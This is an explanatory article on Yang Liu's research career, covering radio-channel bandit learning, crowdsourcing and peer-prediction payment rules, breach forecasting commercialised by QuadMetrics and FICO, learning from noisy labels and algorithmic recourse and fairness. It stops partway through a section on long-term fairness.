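# Yang Liu of UC Santa Cruz: career and research from Michigan and Harvard to ByteDance

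## Who is Yang Liu, and what did he work on at Michigan?

Yang Liu is a professor of computer science and engineering at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and has also worked at ByteDance Research, a research group at the company behind TikTok. He studies machine learning from unreliable data and how programs trained on such data affect the people they make decisions about. His doctorate is in electrical engineering, and many of his early papers are about radio networks.

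| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| before 2012 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Bachelor's degree |
| to 2015 | University of Michigan | Master's degrees in electrical engineering (2013) and mathematics (2014), PhD in electrical engineering (2015) |
| 2016–2018 | Harvard University | Postdoctoral fellow |
| from 2019 | UC Santa Cruz | Faculty member in computer science and engineering |
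| 2020s | ByteDance Research | Industry research |

The University of Michigan's *Alumni in Academia* lists his three Michigan degrees and his adviser, Mingyan Liu. It dates his PhD to 2015, as do two speaker biographies, IEEE.tv's *Yang Liu* and the University of Washington's *Yang Liu*. One UC Santa Cruz group page gives 2019, but that date doesn't fit a fellowship that began in 2016.

Hundreds of researchers share his name. The computer science bibliography dblp numbers them and lists him as *Yang Liu 0018*. Number 0019 was also at Michigan, in the School of Information, and number 0030 was at Harvard Medical School. He is most easily confused with a security engineer at ByteDance, whose personal page, *Yang Liu*, lists a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University, a 2019 doctorate from the Australian National University and a job in ByteDance's Security Department since 2020. Degrees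 and co-authors are a safer way to tell the two men apart than subject matter, because both have published in the same networking journal and written about "gossip" algorithms, in which computers on a network pool information by exchanging it with their neighbors.

### Some vocabulary

A machine learning program learns a rule from examples, called its training data. In the simplest case, each example has a label, such as "cat" for a photograph, and the program learns to label new examples. A program that sorts cases into categories this way is called a classifier. Many classifiers first produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as a "yes".

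Labels usually come from people, who make mistakes. Ground truth is the correct answer that a report, label or prediction could be checked against, and much of Liu's work concerns situations where nobody has it. His later work also deals with large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from large amounts of it, and with alignment, the effort to make a model behave according to human intentions and values.

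### Choosing a radio channel

A radio transmitter can often choose among several channels whose quality changes from moment to moment. It can learn a channel's quality only by trying it. Testing poor channels wastes time, but a transmitter that never tests may get stuck on a mediocre one. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. They judge a strategy by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than an ideal strategy that knows the payouts in advance. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

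*Online Learning in Opportunistic Spectrum Access* (Tekin and Liu, 2010), which Mingyan Liu wrote with an earlier student, compared the transmitter with an ideal one that always uses the channel with the best average. Yang and Mingyan Liu considered this standard too weak in *An Online Approach to Dynamic Channel Access and Transmission Scheduling* (Liu and Liu, 2015). A channel with a poor average may be excellent at a given moment, and a transmitter that knows the odds can exploit that by switching channels or waiting. They therefore measured "strong regret", the shortfall against a good policy of this more flexible kind.

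In one of their two cases, several users compete for a single channel. The user who wins a turn sees the channel's current quality, *X*, and either transmits for *K* time slots or gives up the turn so that everybody competes again. The best rule is to transmit whenever *X* is at least some threshold *x*\*, which solves

$$E[\max(X-x^*,0)] = x^*\cdot\frac{\zeta}{p_s K}$$

Here ζ is the time one attempt to win the channel takes and *p*ₛ is the chance it succeeds, so ζ/*p*ₛ is the average wait for a turn. The left side is the expected gain from one more draw, and the right side is the loss from waiting for it. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and winning a turn takes a tenth as long as a transmission. The threshold is then about 1.75, and users who follow it also get a long-run rate of about 1.75, compared with 0.91 if they transmit at every opportunity.

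Solving that equation requires knowing how *X* behaves, which Liu and Liu's algorithm learns as it runs. By round *t* it needs at least *L* · *t*ᶻ · log *t* samples from each source, where *L* and *z* are constants that the designer sets. If any source has fewer, the algorithm samples it. Otherwise it computes the best policy by treating its estimates as correct, with a margin for error that narrows over time. Liu and Liu proved that total strong regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof also covers their second and harder case, in which one user can probe several channels, with a small penalty for each probe, and may also use a channel without probing it.

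They simulated that second case with five channels over 4,000 rounds. The algorithm collected more reward than a policy that knew from the start which channel had the best average and always used it. Its results depended heavily on *z*. With *z* at 1/4, the average reward was 0.356 per round, against 0.27 for picking channels at random, but with *z* at 1/2 it fell to 0.194. The reward fell because the formula then requires over 5,000 samples of each channel by round 4,000, so the algorithm never stops exploring. Yet the value of *z* that best balances the two parts of the proved bound is higher still, at 2/3 for channels like the simulated ones. The guarantee concerns the very long run, so someone with only a few thousand rounds would have to tune the constants by experiment.

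### Trusting workers when nobody knows the answers

Liu and Liu (2015), in *An Online Learning Approach to Improving the Quality of Crowd-Sourcing*, presented at the SIGMETRICS conference, applied online learning to crowdsourcing, in which a company might pay strangers online to label photographs. The company chooses among workers much as a transmitter chooses among channels. But while a transmitter learns how good its chosen channel was, the company receives only the workers' answers and has no correct labels to check them against.

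Learning is possible here because agreement between workers carries information. Take three people who answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. A and B are right 80% of the time, and C is right 60% of the time. A and B then agree on 68% of the questions (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%), while C agrees with each of them on only 56%. Somebody who sees nothing but these agreement rates can work backward. If two workers have accuracies *p* and *q* and agree on a share *a* of the questions, then

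$$2a-1=(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Three pairs of workers give three equations, and accuracies of 80%, 80% and 60% solve them.

Accuracies of 20%, 20% and 40% also fit the same data. More data will not rule out this second solution, in which everybody is wrong more often than right, so one has to assume that the crowd as a whole is more accurate than a coin toss. It is just as important to assume that people make mistakes independently, because if A copies B, the two always agree and both look excellent. At Harvard, Liu took up peer prediction, which scores a person's report against other people's reports and has the same difficulties.

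### Forecasting security breaches

The Michigan project with the widest reach outside the university was about computer security. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 paper for the USENIX Security conference, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast which organizations would suffer a security incident, using only what an outsider can observe.

They looked first for signs of poor network management, and used five:

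- domain name servers that answer queries from anyone, which attackers can use to flood a third party with traffic;
- name servers without a standard protection against forged replies;
- erratic announcements in BGP, the system through which networks tell each other where to send traffic;
- website certificates that browsers do not trust;
- mail servers that forward email for strangers.

An intruder may not use any of these faults to get in, but the reasoning is that an organization that leaves them in place probably neglects other things too.

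The other signs came from malicious activity. Eleven blacklists provided daily records of internet addresses that sent spam, hosted phishing pages or malware, or scanned other networks for weaknesses. For each organization, Liu and colleagues counted the blacklisted addresses on each of 60 days, separately for spam, phishing and scanning, which gave 180 numbers. They added 72 statistics describing how bad the activity was during the good and bad spells in each series, how long the spells lasted and how often they occurred. Long bad spells mean that a network's staff are slow to clean up. With the five management faults and the organization's size, this made 258 features.

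For ground truth, they used three public collections of incident reports covering August 2013 to December 2014. About 700 usable reports came from the VERIS Community Database, 300 from the blog Hackmageddon and 150 from the Web Hacking Incidents Database. They left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders. Most of the remaining incidents were attacks on websites, so "breach" here often means a defaced page rather than a stolen customer database. Matching reports to networks took manual work and some compromise. For example, when hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers recorded Linode's entire network as the victim because the site's address belonged to that hosting company.

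The classifier was a random forest, a set of decision trees, each built from a random part of the data, that together produce a risk score between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained it on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half, together with randomly chosen organizations that had no reported incident. Splitting by date was the right choice, because a random split would have let the classifier train on incidents later than those it was tested on. At one threshold, it flagged 90% of the organizations that went on to have a reported incident (the true positive rate) and 10% of the others (the false positive rate). At another, the rates were 88% and 4%. On the VERIS data, the classifier still performed well when the forecasting window grew from one month to a year.

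The paper also examines the five most prominent breaches of 2014. With a threshold of 0.85, the method would have flagged four of them and missed Target, which scored 0.84. I would not give this result much weight. Home Depot's score was exactly at the threshold, and the score shown for JP Morgan Chase belonged to a hosting service that the bank used. Sony is among the four flagged, although Liu and colleagues write that their method is not aimed at politically motivated attacks like that one.

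### How many of the warnings would be false?

Even with error rates of 10%, most of the classifier's warnings would be false, because reported incidents are rare. The study had fewer than 1,000 victim organizations, against roughly 2.9 million networks with no reported incident. If there were exactly 1,000 victims, running the classifier on all of them and all the other networks would give 900 correct warnings and 290,000 false ones, so about one warning in 320 would be right. The stricter setting, which detects 88% of victims with a 4% false positive rate, improves this to about one in 130.

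Many organizations keep their incidents quiet, so the true rate is certainly higher. If 1% of organizations had an incident, then among 10,000 of them the classifier would correctly warn 90 and wrongly warn 990. Around 92% of the warnings would still be false. The paper's headline figure of 90% overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the warnings are, since Liu and colleagues note that a classifier that never warned anybody would be more than 99% accurate.

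In both examples, a flagged organization has between eight and nine times the average risk. That is useful to an insurer setting premiums for thousands of clients, but it is a poor basis for telling one company that hackers are about to get in. The score also doesn't identify a cause. Replacing an untrusted certificate will improve the score but may not make the company any safer. Underreporting makes the test less reliable too, because some of the warnings counted as false may have gone to victims who never came forward. The features leave out the line of business, so a bank and a library with similar networks get similar scores. Liu and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the chance of falling victim if somebody attacks.

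### QuadMetrics and FICO

QuadMetrics, a company in Ann Arbor, sold this kind of forecast. Xconomy's *FICO Buys QuadMetrics to Help Measure Corporate Cybersecurity Risk* dates its founding to 2014, and the University of Maryland's *FICO purchases alums' cyber risk startup* reports a license from the University of Michigan in 2015. Slides by Karir, Liu and colleagues, also titled *Cloudy With a Chance of Breach*, list insurers and firms that want to check their suppliers among the likely customers. FICO, the company behind the American consumer credit score, bought QuadMetrics for an undisclosed sum. Mergr's *FICO Acquires QuadMetrics* gives the date as June 14, 2016.

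Yang Liu's IEEE.tv biography describes his forecasting work as "successfully commercialized and acquired by FICO", which is fair as a description of the research, since he was first author of the paper. But the University of Maryland names QuadMetrics' leaders as Wesley Huffstutter, the chief executive, Manish Karir, the chief technology officer, and Mingyan Liu, the chief science officer. The paper lists a QuadMetrics affiliation for Karir and Mingyan Liu, and only a Michigan one for Yang Liu, who was at Harvard by the time of the sale.

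According to PYMNTS's *FICO To Launch Corporate Security Score*, QuadMetrics advertised 90 percent accuracy in predicting a company's chances of being attacked. That matches the 2015 paper's overall accuracy, but a classifier that never warns would score higher on that measure. FICO later sold a Cyber Risk Score, and an industry analysis that FICO quoted describes a model trained on outcomes at both breached and non-breached organizations, the same basic design as the paper's. Karir stayed with the product and became a vice president at FICO.

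## What did he study at Harvard about getting honest answers?

Liu's crowdsourcing work at Michigan assumed that each worker had a fixed accuracy, which the buyer had to discover. At Harvard he studied workers who decide how hard to try. Someone who earns a few cents for labeling a photograph can look carefully, guess or lie, and a buyer who doesn't have the correct label can't tell which. Information elicitation is the design of payments or scores that make honest, careful reporting a person's best choice.

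His host was Yiling Chen, a Harvard computer scientist, and they kept collaborating after he left for Santa Cruz. A 2017 notice from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS), *Postdoc Yang Liu Publishes in the 18th ACM Conference*, identifies him as its postdoctoral fellow and Chen as his co-author.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme pays two raters whenever their answers match. Suppose they judge whether websites contain adult content, half the sites do, and an honest rater is right 80% of the time. Two honest raters will match on 68% of the sites. If both say "yes" to every site without looking, they match on all of them, so they earn more for no work. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither rater gains by switching alone. A rater who switched to honest answers would match the other's constant "yes" only half the time.

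Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, cite experiments on peer prediction in which participants reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one.

A payment rule that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013 removes the profit by subtracting the agreement one would expect from chance. For a task that raters *i* and *j* share, each receives

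$$\mathbf{1}[\text{answers match}]-\big[f_i f_j+(1-f_i)(1-f_j)\big]$$

where *f* is the fraction of "yes" answers a rater gives on other tasks, which the two do not share. Two raters who always say "yes" get 1 − 1 = 0. The honest pair gets 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Two raters who look carefully and then both reverse every answer also get 0.18, but they have done the same work for the same money, so they have little reason to bother.

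### Learning how much to pay

Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, used this rule and asked how large the payment should be. The buyer multiplies the payment by a bonus level *B*. In their model, careful work has a cost that varies between workers and tasks. A worker takes care only when that cost is below a threshold that depends on *B*. The buyer wants accurate majority votes without overpaying, but doesn't know the costs or how accurate careful workers are.

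In *Learning to Incentivize*, an earlier paper by Liu and Chen, workers reported their costs along with their answers and were paid for plain agreement, which left the method open to the "yes" trick. The 2017 method needs only the answers, because the buyer can infer the workers' average accuracy from how often their answers match, as in Liu's Michigan work. The buyer can then treat bonus levels as the arms of a bandit problem, trying each one and estimating the accuracy it produces.

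Workers who understand this have a reason to slack when the bonus is low, because slacking makes careful work look expensive and pushes the bonus up. Liu and Chen split the crowd at random into two groups and set each group's bonus from the other group's answers, so slacking cannot raise a worker's own future pay. The whole crowd could still agree to slack until the bonus rises, but they showed that a worker who happens to find a task easy gains by breaking the agreement.

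They proved that regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), leaving out logarithmic factors. The upper limit on average loss per round therefore shrinks with the fourth root of *T*, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. That is slow for a buyer collecting a few thousand labels. The paper is purely theoretical, with no trial on paid workers, and its main model assumes that workers who make the same effort are equally accurate.

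### Using a classifier as the second rater

Peer prediction usually requires the buyer to pay several people for the same task. *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, which Liu and Chen presented in 2017, avoids most of this duplication. To score one worker's label for a website, the buyer trains a classifier on other workers' labels for other websites and compares its prediction with the worker's label. The buyer gives only a small random sample of tasks to a second person, which is enough to estimate how often workers err.

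The other workers' labels contain errors too, so Liu and Chen trained the classifier with a correction for label noise that Natarajan and colleagues had published in 2013. They then used the same correction in the payment formula. Label noise became a main subject of Liu's research at Santa Cruz.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this scheme under fairly weak conditions on the classifier. The best classifier of the chosen type must do better than a coin toss overall and no worse than a coin toss on either kind of website. The buyer must also know what share of the sites truly contain adult content. The scheme removes two equilibria that earlier schemes allowed: always giving the same answer, and everyone reversing their answers.

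A more doubtful assumption is that a worker's chance of error depends only on the true label, not on the particular item. If most workers mistake medical pages for adult content, the classifier can learn the same mistake, and a worker who labels those pages correctly will lose money.

### Surrogate scoring rules

Liu and Chen's best-developed idea concerns forecasts, where people report a probability instead of a yes or a no. When the outcome eventually becomes known, a proper scoring rule solves the problem, since it gives forecasters the best expected score for stating their true belief. One example is the Brier score. For a forecast *q* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not,

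$$S(q,y)=1-(q-y)^2$$

Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.84 from reporting 0.8 and only 0.80 from exaggerating to 1. In general, if the person's belief is *b* and the report is *q*, the expected score changes with *q* at the rate 2(*b* − *q*), so it is highest when *q* = *b*.

Now suppose that nobody will learn *y*, but there is a noisy signal *z* of it. The signal has two error rates: *e*₀ is the chance that it reads 1 when the truth is 0, and *e*₁ is the chance that it reads 0 when the truth is 1. Scoring forecasts directly against *z* would reward people for predicting the signal, errors included. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, used this instead:

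$$R(q,z)=\frac{(1-e_{1-z})\,S(q,z)-e_z\,S(q,1-z)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

The average of *R* equals the score the forecaster would have received against the truth. To prove it, take the case *y* = 1. The signal reads 1 with probability 1 − *e*₁ and 0 with probability *e*₁, so the average is

$$\frac{(1-e_1)\big[(1-e_0)S(q,1)-e_1S(q,0)\big]+e_1\big[(1-e_1)S(q,0)-e_0S(q,1)\big]}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

The two terms in *S*(*q*,0) cancel. The coefficients of *S*(*q*,1) add up to (1 − *e*₀)(1 − *e*₁) − *e*₀*e*₁, which simplifies to the denominator, 1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁, so the expression reduces to *S*(*q*,1). Swapping 0 and 1 proves the other case. The argument works for any proper scoring rule *S* and fails only if *e*₀ + *e*₁ = 1, when the signal is unrelated to the truth.

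Take a forecast of 0.8 for an event that does happen, with *e*₀ = 0.2 and *e*₁ = 0.1. The true scores would be *S*(0.8,1) = 0.96 and *S*(0.8,0) = 0.36. Then

$$R(0.8,1)=\frac{0.8(0.96)-0.1(0.36)}{0.7}\approx1.046,\qquad R(0.8,0)=\frac{0.9(0.36)-0.2(0.96)}{0.7}\approx0.189$$

The signal is right 90% of the time, and 0.9 × 1.046 + 0.1 × 0.189 = 0.96.

The formula stretches the gap between the two possible scores, here from 0.60 to about 0.86, to make up for the times when the signal is wrong. If both error rates were 45%, it would stretch the gap tenfold. A single score would then be a very poor measure of the forecast, and the average would be useful only over a long series of questions.

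### Where the error rates come from

In practice the only available signal is what other people say. Liu and colleagues pick another forecaster at random for each question and draw a "yes" with the probability that person stated. They then work out the error rates from how often such signals agree. If π is the share of events that really happen, the chances that one, two or three peers' signals on the same question all read "yes" are

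$$\begin{aligned}\alpha&=\pi(1-e_1)+(1-\pi)e_0\\ \beta&=\pi(1-e_1)^2+(1-\pi)e_0^2\\ \gamma&=\pi(1-e_1)^3+(1-\pi)e_0^3\end{aligned}$$

Counting the reports gives the left sides, which leaves three equations for three unknowns. With π = 0.3 and the error rates above, the measured shares would approach 41%, 27.1% and 22.4%. As with the Michigan workers, a mirror-image solution fits equally well, here π = 0.7 with *e*₀ = 0.9 and *e*₁ = 0.8.

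Liu and colleagues therefore need four assumptions:

- The questions are independent and similar enough that a person is about equally reliable on all of them.
- Forecasters' information is independent once the true answer is fixed.
- Each forecaster uses the same reporting strategy on every question.
- The share π is not exactly one half, and the buyer knows which side of one half it is on.

They proved that, given these and enough questions and people, honesty is a forecaster's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information. This is stronger than an equilibrium, in which honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too.

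The rule works against the raters who always say "yes", because their signal has *e*₀ = 1 and *e*₁ = 0, and the scheme pays nothing when the two add up to 1. It fails when people coordinate on something that varies from question to question. If forecasters judging scientific papers all say "yes" exactly when the title contains a colon, their signals agree perfectly, the equations return error rates of zero, and an honest newcomer is scored on how well they predict colons. Liu and colleagues concede that no scheme can secure honest answers without ground truth if people share side information of this kind.

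Forecasters who read the same misleading news story produce the same pattern without cheating. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, objected to a related method because it requires that "learning the truth be the cheapest way to coordinate opinion". His objection applies here too, and it is a serious limitation for questions on which the conventional view is wrong. Liu later worked on mistaken majorities with a student. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) considers groups of classifiers whose majority vote is likely to be wrong.

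### Tests on real forecasts

To check whether the assumptions hold well enough, Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 14 sets of human predictions with known outcomes. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting contest. Three came from the 2018 Hybrid Forecasting Competition, organized by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The other seven came from MIT experiments with quiz-like questions on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. IARPA also helped fund the research.

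They computed each person's surrogate score from the other people's reports and compared it with the true score. Under the Brier score, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets, against at most 6 for the next best of four rival methods. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. On average the surrogate score was about 0.79 times the true one, though in theory the factor should be 1. The rule therefore made bad forecasters look better than they were, as one would expect if people share some of their mistakes.

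In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2021), Wang, Liu and Chen ranked forecasters by surrogate score and averaged only the forecasts of the top 10% (or the top ten people, if that was more). They also tried "extremizing", a standard adjustment that pushes a combined forecast away from 50%. The table shows average Brier scores for each group of datasets. Always answering 50% would score 0.5.

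| Source of forecasts | Everyone, plain average | Everyone, extremized | Selected, plain average | Selected, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 sets) | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| IARPA competition (3 sets) | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| MIT experiments (7 sets) | 0.410 | 0.526 | 0.332 | 0.413 |
| All 14 | 0.290 | 0.317 | 0.225 | 0.257 |

Selecting people this way clearly beats a plain average of everyone, but the evidence that it beats extremizing is weaker. Most of the overall advantage comes from the MIT quizzes, where the crowd was often wrong and extremizing made its forecasts worse. On the IARPA data, extremizing everyone's forecasts did as well as any method that used surrogate scores.

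Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores were less reliable there because each person had answered fewer questions, 28 to 37 on average. They had already dropped anyone with fewer than 15 forecasts, which left 87 of 497 people in one of the three IARPA datasets. The method is of little use for people who each make only a few forecasts.

Wang and colleagues also ranked people with four other peer prediction methods, which worked about as well as the surrogate rule for selecting forecasters. The plain averages of the selected forecasters all scored between 0.221 and 0.230 over the 14 sets.

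### Predicting which studies will replicate

Scoring unverifiable forecasts mattered most for SCORE, a project that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2019 to rate the credibility of 3,000 papers in the social and behavioral sciences. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes one of two teams that asked crowds to predict which findings would hold up if the study were repeated. Liu was the corresponding author, and the team included Chen and Wang from Harvard and researchers in New Zealand and Virginia.

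They started from prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if a study replicates, so the price can be read as the probability of replication. Earlier markets had correctly predicted the results for 73% of 104 studies. But SCORE planned only about 250 replications, so more than 90% of the papers would never be tested, and traders had no reason to think about those. The team's solution was to choose studies by lottery and scale up the winnings. If a study has a 5% chance of selection, a winning contract pays 20 times as much, so before the lottery every study is equally worth a trader's effort.

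Traders still had to wait about a year for their money, so the team used surrogate scoring rules to pay some prizes sooner. Each monthly round began with a week of individual surveys, in which participants forecast claims in 30 batches. The team computed surrogate scores from the survey answers alone and immediately paid prizes to the top forecasters in each batch.

For the first round of 300 claims, the team recruited 508 eligible participants. Of these, 218 traded, making 1,729 trades, or fewer than six per claim. Liu and colleagues report that participation rose after the prizes began, but they had no comparison group to rule out other causes. They also found that survey forecasts weighted by surrogate score correlated strongly with market prices. This is weak support, because the surveys and markets drew on the same pool of people, and any shared misconception would show up in both. They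 wrote that without outcomes, "we cannot claim too much" about having found the real experts.

The assumption that the buyer knows whether the true rate is above or below one half is also questionable for replication, because earlier replication projects in these fields had success rates ranging from 39% to 62%. Liu and colleagues consider this easy to find out, and they use a journal's replication rate as their example. If the buyer guessed wrong, the equations would return the mirror-image solution, and the rule would score every forecast against the opposite of the truth. The forecast of 0.8 in the example above would then score 0.36 on average instead of 0.96.

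## What has he done at UC Santa Cruz on flawed data and fairness?

Liu joined the computer science and engineering faculty at UC Santa Cruz in 2019. At Harvard he had studied peer prediction as a way to pay people, and one of his first projects at Santa Cruz adapted it to train classifiers on labels that may be wrong.

### Peer loss

To train a classifier, a programmer repeatedly adjusts it to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. When some labels are wrong, a low loss may only mean that the classifier has learned the mistakes. The correction that Liu and Chen borrowed from Natarajan and colleagues removes this distortion, but the user has to supply the error rates. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, proposed a loss that doesn't contain them:

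$$\ell_{\text{peer}}=\ell\big(f(x_n),\tilde y_n\big)-\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_j\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, which compares the prediction for example *n* with that example's noisy label. The second compares the prediction for another example, *i*, with the noisy label of a third, *j*, both drawn at random. This turns Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule into a loss, with the classifier in place of one rater and the noisy labels in place of the other. The classifier gets no credit for agreement that would happen by chance.

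Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs. Annotators label 60% of the cats "dog" and 10% of the dogs "cat", so 75% of all labels are "dog".

| Classifier | Disagrees with the photo's own label | Disagrees with a random photo's label | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 35% | 50% | −0.15 |
| Always "dog" | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Has memorized every label | 0% | 37.5% | −0.375 |

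On the noisy labels, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a lower, and therefore better, ordinary loss than one that is always right, but a higher peer loss. Liu and Guo proved that, in general, if the two classes have error rates *e*₀ and *e*₁, the average peer loss on noisy labels is 1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁ times the average on correct labels. Noise therefore shrinks the differences between classifiers' peer losses but doesn't change their order.

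The last row of the table shows that a classifier flexible enough to memorize its training labels still gets the best score on them. It can't do that on new photographs, where the errors fall elsewhere, so the guarantee needs plenty of data. Under Liu and Guo's error bound, the error rates in this example would require about 11 times as many photographs as clean labels would.

The proof has three conditions. The labels' two error rates must add up to less than 1, labeling mistakes must depend only on the true class and not on the particular photograph, and the classes must be equally common. The third condition is needed because peer loss gives the classifier's error rates on cats and dogs equal weight, however many there are of each. If 60% of the animals were dogs, the chosen classifier's error rate could be up to 20 percentage points higher than that of the best one available. Weighting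 the second term corrects this, but the right weight depends on the labels' error rates. The subtitle's claim of learning "without Knowing Noise Rates" is therefore strictly true only for balanced classes, and somebody with only noisy labels can't verify that the classes are balanced.

Liu and Guo tested peer loss by flipping labels at random in ten standard datasets. With balanced classes and 40% of the labels in each class wrong, peer loss reached 82% accuracy on Splice, a set of DNA sequences. Ordinary training reached 63%, and the older correction reached 75% even though Liu and Guo gave it the true error rates. Peer loss did less well in other tests, such as one on an unbalanced image dataset, where it scored 67% and a rival method scored 86%.

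### How people really mislabel pictures

Random label flips satisfy the condition that mistakes depend only on the true class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), with Liu as corresponding author, examined whether human mistakes do too. The team collected labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for the training pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are two collections of tiny photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes, whose correct labels were already public. The new labels are known as CIFAR-N.

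Three workers labeled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, at a base rate of 3 cents per ten pictures. Workers who did more tasks than average received a large bonus. The researchers never checked answers against the correct labels and blocked only workers whose answers followed a regular pattern. The pay therefore rewarded quantity over care, the problem Liu had worked on at Harvard. Better-paid workers might well have made fewer mistakes.

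Individual labels were wrong 17% to 18% of the time, and a majority vote of three labels cut this to 9%. For CIFAR-100, one worker per picture chose one of 20 broad groups and then a specific class. Of the specific labels, 40% were wrong.

In CIFAR-10, 40% of the pictures got a wrong label from at least one of three workers. If the workers had made mistakes independently at the same rates, the figure would have been about 44%, so their mistakes tend to fall on the same pictures. The published totals also imply that all three workers gave the same wrong answer on about 240 pictures, and a payment rule based on agreement would reward those answers.

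Workers confused trucks with cars and deer with horses far more often than they confused unrelated things. Simulated noise can copy that pattern by using a different error rate for each pair of classes, but it misses variation within a class. Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures in each class into five groups by appearance and found that the pattern of mistakes differed between groups by much more than chance could explain. Some of the answers counted as mistakes were reasonable. For pictures of a man holding up a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

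These differences affect training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 6 points higher with simulated errors at matching rates than with one worker's labels. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only about 1 point.

Two methods in the comparison below do more than change the loss. Hao Cheng, Liu and others designed CORES\* for label noise that varies between pictures, and it filters out suspicious labels during training. Divide-Mix, from another group, sets such labels aside and treats the pictures as unlabeled. The "worst" column uses a wrong label for every picture that at least one worker mislabeled.

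| Test accuracy (%) | One worker | Majority vote | Worst | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0 | 87.8 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Peer loss | 89.1 | 90.8 | 82.0 | 57.6 |
| CORES\* | 94.5 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 55.7 |
| Divide-Mix | 95.2 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.1 |

Peer loss helps even though human labeling errors violate one of its assumptions, but sorting good labels from bad ones, as Divide-Mix does, helps considerably more. Divide-Mix also uses two networks and blends training pictures, so not all of its lead comes from how it handles noise.

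### Can a refused applicant change the decision?

A classifier trained on perfect labels can still treat people badly. Liu worked on this problem with Berk Ustun, then at Harvard, and Alexander Spangher, then at the University of Southern California. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) asked whether someone rejected by a model can do anything to change the decision. They called this ability recourse and studied it in linear classifiers, which add up points for each fact about a person and compare the total with a threshold.

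A lender might start every applicant at 4 points, subtract 1 for each credit card, add 3 for a savings account, subtract 8 if the applicant has ever defaulted on a loan, and approve anyone with zero or more points. An applicant with five cards, no savings account and no default has −1 points. She can get the loan by closing one card or opening a savings account. A second applicant is identical except for a default ten years ago. Even if he closed all his cards and opened a savings account, he would have −1 points, so the lender will refuse him for as long as it uses this model.

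With three facts, anyone can check this by hand. For larger models, Ustun and colleagues wrote the problem as

$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

where *x* describes the applicant, *a* is a set of changes and *A*(*x*) contains only the changes open to that person. Age can't change, for example, and education can only go up. Standard optimization software either finds the cheapest successful change or proves that none exists, in under a tenth of a second. By running it repeatedly, a lender can produce a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each reverse the decision. American lenders already have to tell refused applicants the main reason, but a reason such as a short credit history may give them nothing to act on.

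Ustun and colleagues measured the difficulty of a change in percentiles. A cost of 0.2 means that the person must move at least 20 percentiles, relative to other people, on some feature. They then audited credit models of their own:

- On data about 30,000 credit card holders, they varied a routine setting that makes a model use fewer features. Accuracy barely moved, but the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39 and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. Asking about recent defaults instead would restore recourse.
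- On a second dataset, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median cost for young adults rose from 0.14 to 0.66.
- On a third, they withheld applicants' sex from the model. The cost of recourse still differed between men and women with similar predicted risk.

The method finds changes that would improve an applicant's score, but they don't always make the applicant a better borrower. One sample flipset for a 28-year-old includes going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one such payment. Flipsets also leave out features that should stay the same, so an applicant who follows the advice may still be refused if another feature gets worse. The proof that no recourse exists works only for linear models.

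### When fairness rules backfire

Recourse concerns one person and a fixed model, whereas *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) studies whole groups over many rounds of decisions. Yang Liu and his doctoral adviser, Mingyan Liu, were among the co-authors.

In their model, a lender sees each person's score and approves those above a threshold. It can't see whether they are qualified, meaning that they would repay. The decision then affects whether they are qualified in the next round. If *g*₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and *g*₀ the chance that an unqualified one becomes qualified, the qualified share of a group, α, changes according to

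$$\alpha_{t+1}=g_1\alpha_t+g_0(1-\alpha_t)$$

Both chances depend on whom the lender approves. Approval can give people a "leg-up", for instance if a loan pays for training, or cause a "lack of motivation" because they already have what they wanted.

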